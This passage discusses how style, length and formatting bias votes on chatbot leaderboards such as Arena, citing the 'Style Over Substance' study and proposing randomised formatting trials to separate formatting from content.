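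Sometimes style is what the user wanted. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time on Arena, which the site attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. The right adjustments also depend on what the ranking is meant to measure. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. The adjusted scores are better for finding out which model gives the best answers, but people choosing a chatbot for daily use have good reason to care about speed.

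Still, there is good evidence that voters reward style more than they should. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Developers can also lengthen answers far more easily than they can make them more accurate, so an unadjusted leaderboard rewards padding.

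An experiment could separate the effect of formatting on votes from the effect of content, much as swapping the order of answers isolates the effect of position. A leaderboard could show the same answer with headings and bold type to a random half of voters and without them to the other half. Any difference in votes would come from the formatting, though some of it might reflect real help to readers. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on both formatting and length. Length is harder to test because a shorter version of an answer usually leaves something out.
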